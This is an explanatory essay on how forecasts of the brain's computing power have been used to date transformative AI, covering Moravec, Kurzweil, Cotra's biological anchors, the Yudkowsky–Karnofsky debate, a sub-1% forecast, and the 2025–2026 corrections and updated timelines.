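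Moravec predicted in 1998 that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS, his estimate for the brain, before 2030. He thought human-like machines would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000. AI programs in 1998 ran on computers of about 500 MIPS, so computers had to become 200,000 times as fast, which takes between 17 and 18 doublings. With a doubling every year, as in the late 1990s, they would have reached that speed in about 2016. A doubling every 18 months gives 2024, and one every two years gives 2033.

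The hardware half of Moravec's forecast was about right if the arithmetic done by AI chips counts. At the H100's 2024 price, 10^14 FLOP/s costs about $2,500 at 16 bits and half that at 8 bits, and the next generation of chips has roughly halved both figures. But Moravec measured computing power in general-purpose instructions, and AI chips reach that speed on little besides multiplying large tables of numbers. He made the same distinction when he rated Deep Blue at 3 million MIPS for chess and only 1,000 MIPS for anything else. A desktop processor with sixteen cores, each completing about 2×10^10 instructions a second, runs at 320,000 MIPS, about 1/300 of his target.

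To forecast abilities, Moravec pictured human skills as a landscape that computers slowly flood. Arithmetic and memorising lay in the lowlands, chess and proving theorems in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He expected the water to cover the peaks within about fifty years, by about 2048. The order has held up fairly well. In 1996 a program proved a conjecture that had stood for sixty years, after running for five weeks on a 50 MIPS computer. Thirty years later, AI was resolving many long-standing open problems while robots still struggled with ordinary objects. He was less accurate about social interaction, since machines could hold a conversation long before they could use their hands like people.

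In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Ray Kurzweil estimated that 10^16 calculations per second would be enough to do what the brain does, and that emulating a particular person's brain in detail would take 10^19. He expected $1,000 to buy 10^16 calculations per second by about 2020. In 2024, that much computing power took ten H100s, which cost about $250,000. If performance per dollar keeps improving by 49% a year, $1,000 will buy it in about 2038.

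Kurzweil also expected a computer to pass the Turing test, in which a judge has to tell a machine from a person through conversation alone, by 2029. That date is still ahead, but this forecast already looks much better than his hardware forecast, because a program that converses well turned out to need far less than 10^16 operations per second. Kimi K2.5 writes faster than anyone speaks using about 3×10^12. Emulating a person, however, takes more than the computing power he estimated. Many companies own ten thousand H100s, which together provide 10^19 FLOP/s, but nobody can emulate a person because nobody has the wiring data.

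### Cotra's biological anchors

Moravec and Kurzweil compared the brain with a computer running a finished program. In a 2020 draft report, Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked instead how much computation it would take to train transformative AI. Her colleague Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, describes this as AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. According to Epoch AI's summary, the report treats compute as a key bottleneck, which gives forecasters a measurable quantity to track.

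Cotra started from Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s. She assumed that AI systems would be less efficient than the brain and estimated that running a transformative model would take about 10^16 FLOP/s. She then estimated training compute using six "anchors", guesses based on different biological comparisons. Ahuja and Schmidt, who re-examined one anchor in 2023, note that all six give the compute needed with 2020 algorithms.

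Three of the anchors treat the transformative model as a very large neural network and multiply:

FLOP/s of the model × seconds per training example × number of examples

The middle term is the task horizon, the time a model has to act before it gets feedback on how well it did. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once, while one that runs a business may have to wait months. A network of roughly the brain's size, with 3×10^14 parameters, would need about 10^13 examples. Training it would take 10^16 × 1 × 10^13 = 10^29 FLOP with a horizon of one second, and 10^34 FLOP with a horizon of a day, or about 10^5 seconds.

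| Anchor | What it assumes | Rough training FLOP | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | AI learns from about as much computation as a growing child | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Feedback within seconds or minutes | 10^29 to 10^32 | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback within hours or days | 10^32 to 10^35 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback after weeks or years | 10^35 to 10^38 | 15% |
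| Genome | The model has about as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Evolution | Developers must repeat all the computation in animal brains since neurons evolved | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six are too low.

The lifetime anchor starts from 10^15 FLOP/s for 10^9 seconds, or 10^24 FLOP. Cotra raised it to about 10^28, partly because engineered things are often much less efficient than their natural counterparts. The evolution anchor multiplies about 10^25 FLOP/s, for all the animals alive at one time, by about 10^16 seconds, which gives the 10^41 FLOP in Cotra's report. Nearly all of that computation was in tiny worms, because there are so many of them. Rerunning evolution could take more than this, since the program would also have to simulate the animals' environment. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 retrospective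 by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives the evolution anchor as 10^45 FLOP instead.

To turn these amounts into dates, Cotra projected how fast computation would get cheaper, how much more developers would spend on it, and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the amount needed. The resulting median date was about 2050.

### When training runs passed a human lifetime

The lifetime anchor without Cotra's adjustment provides the most direct test of a threshold at brain scale. If a network needs about as much computation to learn as a person does, something should have changed when training runs passed that amount:

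| Brain estimate (FLOP/s) | Lifetime compute (FLOP) | When training runs passed it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 | 2017, with the game-playing program AlphaGo Zero |
| 10^15 | 10^24 | Around the start of 2022; PaLM used 2.5×10^24 that year |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | Early 2025, with models such as GPT-4.5 |
| 10^21 | 10^30 | About 2030, if training compute keeps growing fivefold a year |

Nothing general happened at the lowest estimate. AlphaGo Zero played superb Go and could do nothing else.

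The evidence is less one-sided at the middle estimate. The largest version of PaLM was among the first models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and PaLM was also the first model to succeed at many BIG-Bench tasks. But some of those jumps came in a smaller version trained with less than a third of 10^24 FLOP, and even the largest version did no better than chance on many other tasks. The length of task that models could complete doubled about four times in the nearly four years between GPT-2 and the first ChatGPT model, then about nine times in the next three years. Progress therefore sped up after training runs passed the middle estimate, but this happened over several years, and part of the gain came from a new method, training models to reason.

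The effect of crossing 10^26 FLOP is easier to judge. GPT-4.5 brought only moderate gains, and Epoch AI's combined capabilities index rose in modest steps over the following year.

Cotra's adjusted figure of 10^28 FLOP fared no better, because AI had passed it too by 2025. The figure assumes 2020 algorithms, and algorithms have since improved about threefold a year, according to Alexander's retrospective. Five years of that improvement make Grok 4's 5×10^26 FLOP equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms.

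People who believe in the threshold can still switch to a higher estimate of the brain's compute. The estimates are so widely spread that training runs will keep passing them from 2017 to 2030, and any striking advance will fall close to one. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4, the largest runs of late 2026 used about 5×10^27 FLOP. That is the lifetime compute of a brain that performs 5×10^18 operations per second, half of Kurzweil's figure for emulation. Someone could now say that crossing a threshold at that level explains the year's mathematical results. The claim would be much more convincing if they had named the figure beforehand.

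### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

Yudkowsky had argued in 2021 that there was no reason to expect anything in particular to happen when computers reached these numbers. In an imaginary dialogue with Open Philanthropy, he objected that brains, evolution and AI developers use computation so differently that knowing how much one of them needs is almost no help in estimating how much the others need. He pointed out that the brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He thought Moravec had made this mistake by basing his forecast on the computing power of a single brain, and that Cotra was repeating it with a more elaborate model.

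Yudkowsky also noticed that Cotra's median was exactly thirty years away. According to a half-serious rule named after the writer Charles Platt, forecasters always put strong AI thirty years in the future. He suspected that a model with so many adjustable parts had let Cotra arrive at a date that already felt reasonable.

In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky replied that he accepted most of the specific criticisms of the method but still found the anchors useful as a limit. He argued that by the time somebody can afford to train a brain-sized network by brute force, somebody will probably have succeeded that way or found a cheaper way. A new kind of algorithm would then make the forecast too late, but not make the calculation pointless. He noted that even the evolution anchor implied about a 50% chance of transformative AI this century.

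Karnofsky replied that the 20-watt example would be a good comparison only if AI had improved steadily as it used more power, and had reached insect-like abilities at about an insect's power consumption. Computation came much closer than power to fitting that pattern. He also defended Moravec, who in 1988 had predicted human-level machines for 2010 to 2020. Karnofsky found this prediction impressive compared with the usual view at the time, that such machines were nowhere in sight.

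The main disagreement was over whether the brute-force approach would work at all. Yudkowsky suspected that a GPT model scaled up to the size of a brain would level off at about the level of ability he expected of GPT-4, which did not yet exist. Karnofsky thought that something not very different from GPT, with decades of further innovation, had a good chance of succeeding.

Neither has been clearly right so far. OpenAI's pretraining loss did level off after GPT-4, when most progress came from reasoning, but it fell steeply in 2026. Alexander considers reasoning models too small a change to count as the new paradigm Yudkowsky had in mind. But he thinks Yudkowsky had a good argument for earlier dates, which was that either deep learning would succeed quickly or researchers would invent something else well before the 2050s.

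Karnofsky's version of the forecast is hard to fault because its upper limit of about 2050 is consistent with almost any earlier date. For the same reason, it is little evidence for a threshold at brain scale. The limit is an estimate of when a known route to transformative AI becomes affordable, and AI could become transformative well before then, gradually or suddenly.

### A forecast of less than 1%

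The brain's computing power can also support a very sceptical forecast. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders listed ten things that would all have to happen and estimated the probability of each, assuming that the earlier ones had happened:

| Requirement | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns faster than people do | 40% |
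| Running it costs less than $25 an hour for each human equivalent | 16% |
| Cheap, good robots exist in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation, caution about AI, wars, pandemics and depressions do not stop it (five separate requirements) | 70%, 90%, 70%, 90% and 95% |

These multiply to 0.4%. The target is demanding because it includes robots that can do physical work as cheaply as people do, so AI that could do only office work and research would not meet it.

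The lowest probability, 16% for the cost of running such a system, depends heavily on the estimate of brain compute and partly reflects the high estimates. An H100 that costs $25,000 and lasts four years comes to about 70 cents an hour, or a little under a dollar with electricity, so $25 an hour pays for nearly thirty of them, which together provide about 3×10^16 FLOP/s. If 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match a person, hardware was already cheap enough in 2024. At the recent rate of decline, prices would take about three more years to fall far enough if matching a person takes 10^17 FLOP/s, and about 26 years, past the 2043 deadline, if it takes 10^21.

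The forecast still has seventeen years to run. Its probabilities for algorithms and chip production look low after the mathematical results of 2026 and the growth in chip sales, though robots remain an obstacle. Multiplying the probabilities of ten requirements also gives a small number even when each is likely, since ten probabilities of 90% multiply to 35%. The method works only if the forecaster raises the later probabilities enough to account for the earlier successes, which is hard to do. For example, people would have much stronger reasons to build chips if the algorithms had already been invented.

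### What the corrections changed

Alexander's retrospective draws on a report card that John Crox published in 2025. Crox was checking a successor to Cotra's model, by Tom Davidson, which allowed for AI speeding up its own development. Alexander compares the growth in effective compute that the two models assumed with Epoch AI's measurements:

| Growth per year | Assumed | Measured |
|---|---|---|
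| Physical training compute | about 2.8× | 3.6× |
| Gain from better algorithms | 1.3× | 3.0× |
| Effective compute | 3.6× | 10.7× |

The forecasters predicted spending and the price of computation well. They did not allow for developers running each training job for longer, which accounts for some of the error in the first row. Algorithms account for about three-quarters of the total error, measured in doublings.

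Cotra had warned that algorithms were the part of the model she had spent the least time on. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months, a 1.7-fold gain each year. She lowered that rate to about 1.3-fold because researchers can work directly on improving an image recognition score, whereas nobody can yet measure progress towards a transformative model. Her adjustment explains about a third of the error in the algorithm figure. The rest came from relying on the AlexNet study, because matching AlexNet had become an easy task with little left to improve, and algorithms have advanced much faster on the hard tasks at the frontier.

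This one parameter has a large effect on the date. Alexander puts the required increase at about twelve orders of magnitude, which takes 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year and 12 years at 10.7-fold. The blogger nostalgebraist had complained earlier that Cotra's complicated model depended on one or two numbers, and had named the algorithm forecast as one of the weak ones. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had objected that the model was overconfident because Cotra used single values for such trends instead of ranges. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those forecasters now consider most likely.

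According to Alexander, Davidson's model predicts human-level AI in 2030 once it has Epoch AI's numbers. Crox found that the new growth rates produced only half of the change, moving full automation of the economy from about 2040 to late 2034. The other half came from lowering the compute that full automation would require, from 10^36 to 2×10^32 FLOP at 2022 efficiency.

Crox based the new requirement on what AI systems could already do, rather than on the brain. He estimated that the systems of late 2024 could do about 2.5% of the work in AI research, and that going from 1% to 100% would take a millionfold increase in effective compute. He then calculated how much further those systems had to go. Brains had only a minor influence on the millionfold figure, since Davidson had considered how animals' behaviour changes with brain size along with six other things.

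The brain anchor therefore had almost no effect on the corrected forecast. It mattered more in Cotra's original, where it set the general scale of the problem. Alexander points out that the very high and very low anchors roughly cancel out, so using only a human brain with a horizon of hours to days gives nearly the same date. He is unsure whether this was good design or luck. The choice of anchor matters less when effective compute grows faster. The lifetime and evolution anchors are thirteen orders of magnitude apart, and growth would take 23 years to cover that gap at the assumed rate but less than 13 at the measured one.

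The corrected date does not confirm the method either. Alexander notes that 2030 matches current opinion, but that opinion is based on the same rapid progress that Crox fed into the model. We can test the method only by seeing whether the predicted AI arrives.

### Cotra's view in November 2026

Cotra moved her median forecast to 2040 in 2022, and she now argues from a different kind of evidence. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) starts from a study by METR, where she works, of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. METR found that the company's AI capabilities had improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the year before, and that AI's contribution was probably the main reason progress was still so fast.

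From this she works out how much faster the researchers themselves must be working. Capabilities depend on algorithms and on training compute. If only the algorithms have sped up, they must be improving two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of each, so doubling or tripling its pace through labour alone takes four to nine times as much labour. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises her estimate to about ten. Anthropic's staff put their own gain at about twelvefold.

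If such gains compound, she writes, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The calculation doesn't need an estimate of brain compute, because it compares AI's work with that of researchers.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded to the same study four days later in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They are forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which published the AI 2027 scenario. All of them now expect that, unless companies deliberately slow down, a company will have AI researchers in 2027 that it would rather keep than its human ones. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Most of their methods extend recent trends, such as the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated.

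These forecasts are based on a short record. METR would not have been surprised by a true speed-up anywhere from 1.3-fold to threefold, and it removed much of its most informative evidence from the public version. Lifland and colleagues estimate a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had implied a less than 4% chance of that much acceleration by November.
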